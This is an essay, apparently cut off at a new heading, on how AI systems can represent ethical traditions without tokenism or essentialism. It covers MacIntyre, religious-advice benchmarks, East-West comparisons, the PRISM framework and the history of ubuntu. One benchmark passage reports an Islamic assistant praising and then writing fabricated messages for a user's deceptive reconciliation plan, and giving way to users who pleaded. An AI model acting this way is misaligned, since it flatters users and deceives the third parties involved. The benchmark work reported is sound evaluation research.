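# Representing ethical traditions in AI without tokenism or essentialism

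## What it means to represent an ethical tradition in an AI system

An ethical tradition is a body of moral teaching, practice and argument that a community carries on over generations, such as Confucianism, Sunni Islam, Roman Catholicism or the southern African ethic of ubuntu. Representing such a tradition in an AI system means giving the tradition some part in what the system can explain, how it advises people, or how it behaves. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than a billion people who now use standalone AI systems each month. Some of them bring moral problems to these systems.

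Representing an ethical tradition in an AI system is part of value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. It is difficult to decide whose values those should be. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting demands of groups with different values. Some developers have turned to religious and philosophical traditions for help with this. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that it has held talks with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

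### Tradition as argument

In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) called a living tradition a "historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* pairs this with his later definition of a tradition as an argument extended through time. Its members start from certain fundamental agreements, which they define and redefine through conflict with outsiders who reject the agreements and with one another over what the agreements mean. Without these agreements, the members would have nothing in common to argue about. But on this account, internal conflict is a sign of health, and a tradition whose members have stopped arguing is in trouble.

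Even basic moral judgments can change within a tradition. Kallenberg points out in *The Master Argument of MacIntyre's After Virtue* that Aristotle considered humility a vice, while the early church fathers championed it as a virtue. Yet MacIntyre places both views in one tradition running from Homer to Aquinas.

A list of rules leaves out most of an ethical tradition. MacIntyre thinks any community with a common project has to prohibit acts such as theft, perjury and the killing of innocents, but that applying rules takes judgement. He illustrates this with the Wampanoag tribe's lawsuit to recover its land in Mashpee, Massachusetts. While the case dragged on, ordinary homeowners could hardly sell their houses. Neither Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which requires knowing who holds just title, nor John Rawls's, which requires knowing who is worst off, was any help, because both facts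 depended on the verdict. The tribe proposed to exempt from its claim every property of an acre or less with a house on it. MacIntyre considers this a just solution, but no rule yields the figure of one acre. A developer who copies a tradition's rules into an AI system therefore captures what its members have settled so far, but very little of how they would settle the next case.

### Essentialism and tokenism

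Essentialism means treating a tradition or a people as having one fixed core that all its members share. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot that Buddhists value detachment. A Buddhist woman in Bangkok asks how to contest her father's will, and the chatbot advises her to let the money go. Many Buddhists would agree that detachment matters, but it is a mistake to assume they would all conclude that this woman should drop her claim. Statements such as "most Theravada teachers hold" or "this school has held since the twelfth century" can be definite without being essentialist, because they allow that other members may disagree and that the view may differ at other times.

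Tokenism means including a tradition or its members for show, with no effect on any decision. In another invented case, a company invites a scholar of ubuntu to comment on its model's written values and prints her photograph in the annual report, but it had already sent the final text to its engineers a week before she arrived. Her comments could not have changed the model, however good they were.

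Essentialism is a mistake in what a developer claims about a tradition, while tokenism is a mistake in how much the tradition counts, and a developer can make both in the same project.

### Where a tradition can enter a model

In the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict words in an enormous collection of text. This text includes scripture, commentary, sermons and sectarian quarrels, along with what outsiders wrote about them, but not customs that nobody wrote down. Training on a lot of text about a tradition also doesn't teach a model when to bring it up. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that current models recognise religion in abstract existential questions but underuse it in everyday questions about grief or relationships.

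Human feedback comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. The method isn't tied to any particular value system, as Laukkonen and colleagues note, so the model learns whatever the raters like. A rater steeped in a tradition could in principle pass on tact and a sense of proportion that would be hard to write down. But a rating records a preference without the reason for it, and if developers pool ratings from rival schools, the model learns a blend that may belong to none of them.

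A constitution is a written statement of values that a developer uses to train a model. In one common method, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to the document, and the developer trains it on the revisions. A constitution can convey principles and the reasons for them, but it cannot by itself fix what the words mean. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a model whose constitution amounted to ten paraphrases of "Be virtuous", so every revision had to draw on whatever concept of virtue the model already had. This leaves a lot open, since Aristotle and the church fathers, for example, viewed humility very differently.

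A system prompt, the instructions that a developer or customer places ahead of a conversation, requires no retraining. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what such text can do. The researchers wrote 555 personal dilemmas across seven religious traditions and a secular control, put them to five models, and pushed back once against each answer. Two language models then judged, on a scale from −1 to +1, whether the advice upheld the user's faith. On the Catholic and Sunni dilemmas, the models averaged −0.03 when they had no information about the user. One line identifying the user as a practising believer raised this to +0.40, and a one-page guide based on the tradition's sources raised it to +0.71. The researchers put this text in the user's message rather than the system prompt, which probably makes little difference. A more serious limitation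 is that one judge was also among the models tested, and no human scored the answers. Still, a short text evidently can have a large effect on a model's advice, though it conveys one writer's version of the tradition and applies only to that conversation.

Some assistants search a library and add relevant passages to the prompt before answering. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), an earlier test confined to Sunni Islam, evaluated Ansari, an Islamic assistant of this kind that runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With no information about the user, Ansari scored +0.48 and Gemini alone scored −0.26. That difference reflects Ansari's prompting as well as its retrieval. When both systems had the same one-page guide, Gemini alone scored slightly higher, at +0.70 to Ansari's +0.66.

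Retrieval supplies wording and sources, but someone or something still has to judge whether a passage fits the case. One test user wanted to reconcile estranged siblings by telling each of them affectionate words that the other had never said. Ansari found a genuine prophetic dispensation for benevolent untruths that make peace, called the plan "highly praised", and wrote the fabricated messages. The response got the lowest possible score. Jurists could argue about the limits of that dispensation, and the passage alone does not settle them.

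Finally, evaluation affects a model indirectly, through developers, who tend to fix what they can measure. After Kadous and Olsen found that Ansari gave way to users who insisted or pleaded, adding a single instruction to hold steady raised its score from +0.48 to +0.84. A test can lead developers to build a standard into a model this way, but only for the questions its makers chose to score.

### Three aims

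People who want an AI system to "represent" a tradition can mean at least three different things, and they often slide between them.

People who want AI to represent an ethical tradition may want a model that knows about it. The standard is then accuracy, including about who disagrees with whom, and it is the same whether the reader is a believer or a student. Exam questions can test much of this knowledge. Kadous and Olsen report that the best model on IslamicLegalBench, which covers seven schools of Islamic jurisprudence, was 68% correct and made things up 21% of the time. MacIntyre asked for more than correct answers. In a passage reproduced in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment Blinded Us*, he wrote that understanding another tradition means trying to give the kind of account an adherent would give.

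Or they may want a model that can speak from within the tradition to someone who belongs to it. Accuracy is not enough for this. In one dilemma from Kadous and colleagues, a new employee has a weekly client call that clashes with Friday congregational prayer. He has decided to pray alone at his desk and wants help making that work. A model called Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a distinct obligation, and then told him that only he could decide whether deferring it was acceptable. As information the answer was sound. As counsel to a Muslim it turned a duty into an option, and the judges gave it −1 and −0.5. (The model had no instruction to advise him as a Muslim, though the question rather gave it away.)

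Advice meets this second aim if it upholds the user's own tradition as its texts state it, and reciting prohibitions is not enough either. Under the scoring guide, an answer to a Catholic whose dying father could choose assisted death could score at most 0 if it said only "the Church forbids it, ask your priest" and left out palliative care and companionship.

Third, people may want the tradition to shape the model's own conduct, whoever the user is. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) contains a prompt of this kind, which calls for answers that follow the ethical teachings of Jesus, with mercy, non-violence and humility, but never explicitly mention Jesus, the Bible or Christianity. Evidence of success has to come from how the model behaves under temptation, because its knowledge is a poor guide. Kadous and colleagues describe VirtueBench, a test in which the model has to act. Models that could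 identify the virtuous option in the abstract chose it far less often when it had a downside. Because most users will not share the tradition, the developer also owes them a justification they could accept, which an accurate encyclopedia entry would not need.

Confusing the aims causes harm. Advice against assisted dying that serves a practising Catholic well would impose on an atheist who never asked for it. A critic who shows that a model is ignorant of Catholic teaching has not shown that it behaves badly, and a company does not make its model a competent adviser to Catholics just by training it to be compassionate.

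### Why the two faults pull apart

Avoiding tokenism means letting the tradition affect what the model does. But it can do so only if somebody commits to a definite account of what the tradition teaches, and that commitment creates a risk of essentialism.

Kadous and colleagues first wrote a test for Protestantism with 100 dilemmas covering six denominational families and one guide for all of them. Even with the guide, average scores ranged from +0.79 on the Lutheran dilemmas to +0.32 on the Methodist ones. The test was measuring which denomination the guide resembled, so they withdrew it. They then answered each of 50 ordinary pastoral questions seven times, using the authoritative texts of a different Protestant tradition each time. The concrete advice was identical on 78% of the questions and differed only in emphasis on another 6%. On the remaining 16%, the traditions disagreed in substance,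 mostly about the use of force, oaths, bodily and calendar rules, and money and the household. The final test uses 36 of the questions on which the advice was identical.

That work is careful, but it avoids essentialism mainly by leaving out the questions on which Protestants differ, so it offers no protection to a Mennonite who asks about military service. The researchers concede that they don't yet have a method for these disputed questions, and that a single family of models wrote and compared all seven sets of answers.

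Drawing a boundary around a tradition raises the same problem. The benchmark in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) defines "Christian" by the Nicene Creed, as Catholics, Orthodox and Protestants have received it. This definition is clear and openly stated, but it excludes Latter-day Saints, who call themselves Christians and do not accept the creed. A more general description does not avoid the problem. No denomination would object to the short list of virtues in *Emergent Alignment*, but many Buddhists or secular humanists could also endorse it, so it is doubtful how much of it is distinctively Christian. The list also reduces the religion to a handful of traits, so vagueness can produce both tokenism and essentialism.

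MacIntyre's definition suggests a partial solution, which is to describe the argument within a tradition precisely: what its members agree on, where they disagree, and which school holds each position. This mostly works when a model only has to provide information about the tradition. It works less well for an adherent who must soon decide how to act. Presenting a range of reasonable positions (an approach called Overton pluralism) may be honest but still not give her the ruling of her own school, and the model often has no information about which school she follows.

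### Two objections to the whole project

Some people think that humanity already shares a morality, and that developers should build on it and leave separate traditions alone. A reader commenting on the Association for Psychological Science's notice of the New York Times article *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral. Is Religion Really the Answer?* made a mild version of this case. Citing work by Curry, Whitehouse and others, the reader wrote that people in widely varying cultures agree on a limited number of moral principles, and that a moral machine should know those first and the local variations second. The stronger version leaves out the local variations, so nobody has to choose spokesmen or risk a caricature. It has some support, even from unlikely sources. MacIntyre thinks that communities in any age need much the same basic prohibitions, and Kadous and Olsen classed 98 of their 140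 Islamic dilemmas as ones that anybody might face.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, MacIntyre replies that nobody reasons from outside every tradition, and that liberalism, which began by rejecting tradition in the name of universal reason, became a tradition itself. Kadous and colleagues think they see something similar in chatbots. In low-scoring answers, they kept finding the same commitments, including that personal autonomy comes first, that guilt is a symptom to relieve, and that vows are open to renegotiation. They call this a particular normative tradition that presents itself as neutral. They admit that this is an informal reading of a sample, and it needs a proper test.

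Critics object that if every tradition supplies its own standards, MacIntyre's view leads to relativism. He holds that experience can still expose a tradition's failures, though he grants that this is uncommon. The universalist seems to have a good case about a model's conduct, which needs minimum standards that suit everyone. That case seems weak for the man with the Friday meeting, because no common human principle settles his question.

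Others argue that a business has no mandate to decide what Islam or Confucianism requires, and that a firm with hundreds of millions of users is dangerous, even when it means well, if it tries to make them better people by its own standards. Laukkonen and colleagues favour building AI for human flourishing but share much of this worry, warning of hidden normative beliefs, paternalism, and a single moral chokepoint. The usual answer is that companies cannot abstain. Every lab shapes its models' dispositions, whether or not it calls the result character, as the Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* puts it, so a company that consults no tradition still builds somebody's values into its models.

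That answer is correct, but it shows only that a company cannot avoid having some influence, not that it should add more by adopting a religious ethic for its model. A developer could hold the model's own conduct to a modest set of shared minimum standards, make it knowledgeable, and let users or their communities choose any further guidance. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend something similar when they separate guidance that users have authorised from goals that technologists define for them. The objection then applies mainly to the third aim, and hardly at all to a model that can explain Islamic law accurately or advise a Muslim who has asked for advice as a Muslim.

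## Choosing what to compare: East and West, countries, schools or thinkers

Before developers can teach a model about a tradition, they have to decide what to study and what to compare it with. They might compare the East with the West, China with Germany, the Hanafi school of Islamic law with the Shafi'i, or Mencius with Kant. The choice limits what they can find. If two Confucians disagree about obedience to parents, a comparison of East and West will miss the disagreement, because both count as Eastern.

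The East–West binary, the largest unit of comparison, is very popular. It sorts the world's ethics into two opposed blocs, usually a communal East and an individualist West. Writers on AI ethics often use it because they want to make room for ideas that the industry has ignored.

### The binary in use

Quartz's *The case for uniting the East and West to build ethical AI*, for example, compares the two regions while conceding that each contains a huge variety of traditions. It places deontology, the ethics of duty, and utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest good for the greatest number, on the Western side and calls both individualistic. It places ubuntu, Buddhism and Shinto, which look beyond the individual to the community or to nature, on the Eastern side.

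More careful authors also contrast East with West. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) argues for dialogue between cultures and warns against imposing Western norms, but he illustrates cultural difference with "individual privacy in Europe versus collective harmony in East Asia".

The East-West binary can also shape an experiment. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a questionnaire that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed to measure ten basic values. These fall into four groups: self-transcendence (care for others and for nature), self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness to change, and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble the people in 40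 short portraits, such as a man who likes to be in charge. Segerer takes Confucianism as the model for Asian values in general and describes it as an ethic that puts harmony, hierarchy and duty above personal ambition. Segerer predicted that DeepSeek would score higher than the other two models on self-transcendence and lower on self-enhancement.

Only the prediction about self-enhancement held up. Segerer reads the low scores as consistent with a collectivist culture, but DeepSeek's explanation was that an AI has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also disclaimed any personal desire to impress people, but still chose "a little like me", with the explanation that developers and users judge its performance. The difference looks more like a result of how two companies trained their chatbots to talk about themselves than of a Confucian view of ambition, and Segerer allows for that explanation.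 Segerer made no prediction about conservation, although it is surely the closest match in Schwartz's scheme to an ethic of hierarchy and ritual, and the three models' ratings for it were fairly similar.

One model is too small a sample to represent Asia, and the country where a model was built does not reliably indicate its values. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compares six models built for Indian languages with six global ones and concludes that even the regional models are not aligned with local culture.

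### Four assumptions

Critics have challenged all four assumptions behind the division of ethics into East and West: that each bloc shares an ethic, that the two blocs cover the world, that the line between them is a neutral description, and that each idea belongs to one side.

Neither East nor West has a single shared ethic. In classical China, the followers of Mozi judged customs and policies by whether they made the people richer, more numerous and more orderly, which puts them closer to the utilitarians than to the Confucians they argued with. They fit poorly into the contrast that *AI Ethics Beyond the Anglo-Analytic Approach* (2023) draws between a Chinese philosophy of transformation and interrelatedness and an Anglo-analytic philosophy that treats ethics as calculable. "Anglo-analytic" is at least narrower than "Western", so it leaves room for Western philosophers such as MacIntyre,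 who spent much of his career attacking individualism.

Africa, Islam and Indigenous peoples have no obvious place in a division between East and West. The Quartz article counts Africa and the Middle East as part of the East, which makes ubuntu an Eastern tradition, but it describes no Islamic ideas. Islam fits badly on either side. Muslims share Abraham with Jews and Christians, and their medieval philosophers wrote commentaries on Aristotle, but more than 200 million Muslims live in Indonesia. Changing "Eastern" to "non-Western" includes more people without explaining much about them. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) contrasts the bounded Western individual with the relational ideas of personhood that she finds in most human societies. But some of her examples extend personhood to animals and plants, another ties it to particular places, and ubuntu ties it to the community.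 These ideas probably have little in common beyond not being Western.

The division between East and West has a colonial history. In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary critic Edward Said argued that European scholars, officials and novelists had constructed "the Orient" as a single, timeless and irrational object against which Europe could define itself, and that this picture helped justify colonial rule. Schmer-Galunder makes a related charge against her own discipline, anthropology. She writes that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administrators, and she thinks AI researchers are now about where anthropologists were in 1920. A bad origin doesn't make a claim false, and the version of the contrast that circulates in AI ethics tends to flatter the East. But this history is a reason to distrust an account of Eastern ethics that only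 lists the opposites of Western traits, since its author probably learned little about Asia in writing it.

In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued against the idea that some values belong to the East and others to the West. He was answering governments that used "Asian values" to deflect criticism. He noted that the Indian emperor Ashoka urged tolerance between sects in the third century BCE, and that the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Aristotle wrote about freedom but excluded women and slaves from it. Sen concluded that parts of the modern idea of freedom, and parts of authoritarianism, appear in both East and West, without claiming that Ashoka was a modern liberal. Even Quartz's writer admits that virtue ethics, Aristotle's approach, comes closest to Eastern theories.

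A few striking examples don't show how common an idea was, and Akbar may have been an exception. For people alive today, there are data on how common an idea is.

### How much variation lies between countries

A defender of the binary could give up all four assumptions and keep the weaker claim that people in China and the United States hold different values on average, and that a developer who ignores this will end up imposing American ones. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, accept that a country can stand in for a culture if people within it have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. They pooled 558 studies that used the cultural framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries rather than between them.

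Suppose researchers score people on how much they value obedience, and the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, is then 10. Within countries the variance is 80, so the standard deviation is about 8.9. A developer who knows nothing about a user will typically misjudge her score by about 10 points. Knowing her country reduces that error by 11%, to about 8.9 points.

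The country averages have a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. A country 4.5 points above the average country and one 4.5 points below it are further apart than about five in six pairs of countries. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will still value obedience more than a random person from the higher-scoring one 24% of the time.

Other estimates of the between-country share vary. Taras and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put it at 10–30%, and they report that Hofstede's own figure was 4.2%. The same arithmetic gives:

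| Share of variation between countries | Improvement in a guess about one person | Chance that a random pair reverses the order of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 2% | 38% |
| 20% | 11% | 24% |
| 30% | 16% | 18% |

Each country belongs to one bloc, so the difference between East and West can't account for more of the variation in ethical views than differences between countries do. It accounts for less to the extent that Japan differs from China, or Portugal from Finland.

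*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) came to a similar view from three data sets covering more than 169,000 people. It found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, which the East-West binary assigns to the West. Only conformity values showed a pattern suggesting that whole cultures might share them, which gives some support to those who defend cultural difference.

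Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of a "Confucian" bloc in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?* They surveyed 9,147 businesspeople in 39 societies between 2001 and 2011 and had a computer sort them into ten clusters by their work values, ignoring nationality. If societies had distinctive values, people from similar societies should have landed together. The 1,871 people from China, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan spread over nine clusters, with at most 22% in any one. That cluster also held 28% of the Colombians, compared with 18% of the mainland Chinese. The published percentages can be used to compare these 1,871 people with the 1,071 from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Adding up the share the two groups have in common in each cluster gives an overlap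 of about 77%, so only about 23% of one group would have to change clusters for the distributions to match.

These figures can understate the differences between countries, because careless or misread answers add to the variation within a country but hardly change its average. If countries account for 20% of the total variance and noise of this kind for another 20%, removing the noise raises the countries' share to 25%. There is also no set percentage at which culture starts to matter, so *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* uses personality traits as a benchmark. The cluster analysis exaggerates the scatter because it divides people into ten groups even if their values differ only gradually.

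A bigger limitation is that all these surveys measure residents rather than traditions. The "Confucian" group consisted of people who lived in one of six places, and their answers don't show who had read any of the *Analects*.

Differences between national averages can still be real. With 500 respondents in each country, the sampling error in an average from the obedience example would be about 0.4 points, far too small to explain a gap of nine points. A developer who can set only one default for a whole country will do better with that information than without it. It helps to have a baseline, though. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, warn that looking at a group's values in isolation often gives a distorted picture of its culture. In Segerer's study, anyone who had tested DeepSeek alone might have attributed its high scores for benevolence and universalism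 to Confucian influence, but Gemini and ChatGPT also scored high on both. A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, so it can often ask about that person's values rather than rely on a national average.

### Lessons from comparative philosophy

Survey averages don't help a developer compare the arguments of two traditions. Comparative philosophers, who have long worked on that problem, have become wary of comparisons in which one side sets all the questions. If a developer asks what Confucians think about autonomy, a central concern of Kant's, they will seem to have less to say than Kantians, and the reverse would happen if she asked about mourning one's parents.

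One remedy is to read a text within its own tradition before bringing outside questions to it. Robert Carleo describes this approach in *Transcultural (Post)Comparative Philosophy, Part 1* (2022), a special issue of *Asian Studies* edited by Jana Rošker. His students at East China Normal University, who come from many countries and work mainly in English, interpret early Confucian and Daoist works in their own context and only then apply what they find to contemporary life.

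Comparison should also be able to correct both sides. Coeckelbergh takes this idea from the information ethicist Rafael Capurro, who drew on the interreligious thinker Raimon Panikkar's view that no culture is complete on its own. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, goes further and wants people from different traditions to write AI principles together from the start. By "co-genesis" he means that ethical values arise from encounters between cultures, not only from what each culture passes down. As evidence that something like this already happens, he points to a database of more than 100 AI ethics frameworks from governments, companies and other bodies around the world, in which themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy recur.

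Younas's evidence is weaker than his proposal. He notes that many of the frameworks cite or echo one another and takes this as a sign of dialogue, but it could equally mean that later authors copied earlier ones. Ministries and technology firms wrote many of these documents, so readers may learn little about Confucian or Islamic ethics from them. He also describes co-genesis as an orientation and not a method, so developers have no way to tell when it has taken place. A rough test would be to ask what each party gave up or revised, because if only the non-Western participants changed their vocabulary, the exchange was one-sided.

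A fair comparison also matches texts with texts, laws with laws and practices with practices. The Quartz article breaks this rule when it blames Western theories for people building walls against one another, but says that under ubuntu people seek each other out and hold hands. This compares the alleged behaviour of one society with the ideals of another, and whichever tradition is judged by its ideals will look better.

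Some philosophers doubt that distant traditions can be compared, because they may be incommensurable, with no common standard between them. In a 1991 essay on Confucians and Aristotelians, MacIntyre argued that neither could refute the other from neutral ground, since nobody reasons from outside every tradition, but that each could learn the other's outlook and might then discover failures in its own. Donald Davidson had already raised a more basic objection to incommensurability in 1974. He argued that anyone who can explain in English how another scheme of thought differs has translated much of it, so the two can't be wholly closed to each other. Specialists still disagree about how far an argument can rely on translation. In Rošker's issue, Vytis Silius proposes translation as a philosophical method, and Jaap van Brakel and Ma Lin reply that he overlooks how much the result depends on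 the dominant language.

Davidson seems right about the extreme version, but MacIntyre's milder version matters in practice. A model can explain both Confucian and Aristotelian views of courage without a common standard, but a developer who scores both on a scale from 1 to 10 has to supply one.

### PRISM as a test case

PRISM, an alignment framework proposed by Anthony Diamond (2025), is a useful test of these lessons because it aims to fit many traditions into one scheme. Diamond starts from the brain, where he identifies six "core reflex generators", such as the brainstem for survival and the basal ganglia for habit and social conformity. People can learn to override these reflexes one after another, and he derives seven "basis worldviews" from the successive stages: survival, emotional, social, rational, pluralistic, narrative-integrated and nondual (which dissolves the boundary between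 self and world). When a user asks a question, a language model answers it from each viewpoint, merges the answers, lists the remaining conflicts, proposes fixes for the serious ones and writes a final reply.

Diamond then fits ethical traditions into this structure. He matches utilitarianism with the reflexes that reduce suffering, Kant's ethics with rational consistency, Confucian ethics with the mid-level social reflexes, and Daoism with the nondual viewpoint at the top. From Buddhism he takes a warning against extremes. He doesn't discuss Islam or Christianity there, and he says only that the scheme may be able to accommodate ubuntu and Indigenous philosophies.

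Diamond chose the questions before he turned to the traditions. He had already fixed the number of worldviews at seven, so no tradition could have added an eighth. His condition for including others is that a tradition must express a "legitimate domain of concern", but he doesn't explain who decides what is legitimate, so it is hard to imagine a tradition that would count against the scheme. He also compares whole traditions with brain circuits, which are very different kinds of thing. The binary of East and West returns too, since Kant represents reason and Confucius represents social harmony. A Confucian might object to that contrast, since Mencius argued with kings. Diamond does insist that higher levels aren't better ones, and he connects Confucian self-cultivation with the mastery of lower reflexes.

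Diamond is also wrong that Pareto optimality, the mathematical condition he relies on, guarantees that no tradition's core demands go neglected. A solution is Pareto optimal when no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose two worldviews score three possible answers. Answer A gets 10 from one and 0 from the other, answer B gets 5 from both, and answer C gets 4 from both. Pareto optimality rules out C, because B is better for both worldviews, but it allows A, which gives one of them nothing. Diamond acknowledges that many solutions can pass the test and that choosing among them takes further value judgements, which are the hard part. Moreover, the prototype has no algorithm to compute the balance and instead prompts the language model to find one.

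PRISM may still be worth using as a checklist. Its seven prompts will probably raise considerations that a single prompt would miss, and a written list of conflicts lets a reader see what the model traded away. But it is not a good source for what a Confucian would advise.

### Choosing a unit: the example of privacy

Suppose a hospital in Seoul wants an AI assistant for patients at home, and the developer must decide whether the assistant may discuss a patient's diagnosis with her family. Drawing on Coeckelbergh's contrast, the developer might assume that Koreans put harmony above privacy and let the assistant share everything with the family. A better procedure would go like this.

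1. Write down the decision, not the topic. "Privacy" covers police surveillance, advertising and what a daughter may know about her mother's cancer, and people can feel strongly about one and not another. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, make a similar point when they recommend asking which values matter for a particular AI system, instead of importing a set from standard surveys.

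2. Sort the material by kind and compare like with like. Individual privacy is a legal right and collective harmony is a social ideal, so they make a poor pair. Korean law and European law make a better one, and both give health data special protection.

3. For each kind of material, use the smallest unit that can supply an answer. For the law, that is the country. For an ethical argument, it is a thinker or a passage. For what patients expect, it may be an age group or a congregation, since Seoul has many Buddhists, Protestants and Catholics, and many people with no religion. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (2025) criticises alignment work for reducing culture to static demographic categories, so these groups are only a place to start.

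4. Look for the same idea on the other side. In the *Analects*, a duke praises a man who testified against his father for stealing a sheep, and Confucius replies that among his own people fathers and sons cover for each other. That is a Confucian case for keeping family matters from the state, and its nearest European relative is probably the old rule of English law that protected spouses from having to testify against each other. It gives the family no right to know everything about its members, and Chinese philosophers have argued about the passage for years.

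5. Check the spread before setting a default. If 70% of older patients wanted their families to know and 30% did not, a default of sharing would betray three patients in ten, and nobody can take back a disclosure. The assistant should ask each patient when she signs up.

6. Let the answer change the question. The developer's form may offer only two choices, "patient only" and "share with others", while some families in Seoul want to hear the news together and decide together. If so, the form needs a third choice, and some patients in Hamburg would probably use it too.

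## Studying a tradition as people live it

After choosing what to compare, a developer still needs sources. Textbook summaries and founding texts such as the *Analects* are easy to find, and a developer can easily treat either as the whole tradition. This produces a static account of what a people believes, written in the present tense and without dates.

A fixed description of a tradition leaves out reform. The Catholic catechism of 1992 accepted the death penalty in cases of extreme gravity, and in 2018 Pope Francis changed it to call the penalty inadmissible. A model that learned Catholic ethics from the 1992 text, or from Aquinas, would give an outdated answer on the death penalty. A fixed description also leaves out ritual, since a list of principles can't convey much of what people learn by washing a dead parent's body. It leaves out everyday judgement too, such as how a devout shopkeeper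 decides which customers may pay late.

### How ubuntu became a doctrine

Many authors now explain ubuntu with a proverb from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". The word has a long history in print, but authors began to define it by the proverb only in the 1990s. A developer could easily miss this and copy the proverb into a model's written values as the age-old core of African ethics.

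In *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice* (2013), the philosopher Christian Gade traced the word "ubuntu" through Google Books, which then covered more than ten million texts. He found 31 texts from before 1950 that use the word, the earliest from 1846. As far as he can tell, they all treat ubuntu as a quality that a human being has. Their translations include "human nature", "good moral disposition" and "virtue".

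More than a century passed before anyone in Gade's sources connected ubuntu with a philosophy, as Jordan Kush Ngubane did in 1963. In the 1970s, a few texts equated it with "African humanism". The first book on the subject, *Hunhuism or Ubuntuism* by Stanlake and Tommie Samkange, came out in 1980, as Zimbabwe moved to majority rule. The Samkanges derived a political programme from ubuntu that included a government of national unity, protection for communal land, and using people's fear of aggrieved spirits to prevent murder. Stanlake Samkange recalled that some London-based students sneered when he called himself a Hunhuist during failed constitutional talks in Geneva. He answered that it was the job of intellectuals like them to "distil this philosophy" and show it to the world.

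In South Africa, the Zulu-based Inkatha movement put ubuntu into the school curriculum. The *Dictionary of South African English* entry "ubuntu, noun" quotes newspaper reports on a subject called Ubuntu-Botho in KwaZulu schools (*botho* is the Sotho word for ubuntu). In 1989, some teachers were apprehensive about having to teach what pupils called the "Inkatha" subject.

The earliest text Gade knows that ties ubuntu to the proverb dates from 1992 and is about the humiliation of black passengers in South African taxis. He hadn't found it when he first published his history in 2011, so an even earlier text could still turn up. South Africa's Interim Constitution of 1993 declared "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization" without defining the word. A former member of parliament asked some of the negotiators on Gade's behalf how the word had got into the text, and they couldn't remember.

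Writers were quick to define ubuntu, and Gade thinks one book, Augustine Shutte's *Philosophy for Africa*, may have done much to make the proverb the standard definition. The 1993 South African edition explored the proverb, but Gade found the word "ubuntu" in only one sentence, about the extended family. Shutte added a foreword to the 1995 American edition that presented the book as being about ubuntu, with the proverb at its heart. He later told Gade that he couldn't remember where he had first heard the word. By 1997 an author was writing that ubuntu *means* that a person becomes a person through others, and in 2005 another wrongly called this the literal translation. The word joins a prefix to *-ntu*, the stem of words for human beings, and DSAE translates it as "humanity" or "goodness".

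Gade considers the possibility that the tradition did not change and people only found words for what they had always thought. He replies that a human quality differs from a philosophy, even if the quality somehow contains one, and that the claim about the word's literal meaning is certainly new. This is a good argument about definitions, but it leaves open how much people's outlook changed. There is evidence of continuity. The missionary Godfrey Callaway wrote in 1926 that the qualities that make up ubuntu were "largely social", and in 1991 Archbishop Desmond Tutu explained ubuntu as a sense that "my humanity is bound up in your humanity". Gade's dates also apply only to the pairing of the word with the proverb, and the proverb itself may be very old.

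His sources have a serious gap. As far as he can tell, people of European descent wrote every text mentioning ubuntu from before the 1950s. The early record therefore shows what missionaries and grammarians understood. Black writers were debating colonial rule in isiXhosa newspapers by the late nineteenth century, and a search of scanned books probably misses most of that writing.

Wim van Binsbergen's position in *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society* seems the most defensible. He thinks people imply certain ideas in how they deal with kin and village, and that ubuntu philosophy reconstructs those ideas from outside, in a globalised format. He admits that the age of the ideas is hard to gauge.

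Gade also interviewed South Africans of African descent between 2008 and 2010. From these interviews and written sources, he found that some people define ubuntu as a moral quality of a person, and others as a philosophy, ethic or worldview according to which persons are interconnected. They also disagreed about who counts as a person. Some included every human being, while others included only black people, only those whom the community had incorporated into personhood, or only those who behave acceptably. The proverb's practical meaning depends on who counts as a person, but a model can memorize the proverb without learning about this disagreement.

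### What ethnographers look for

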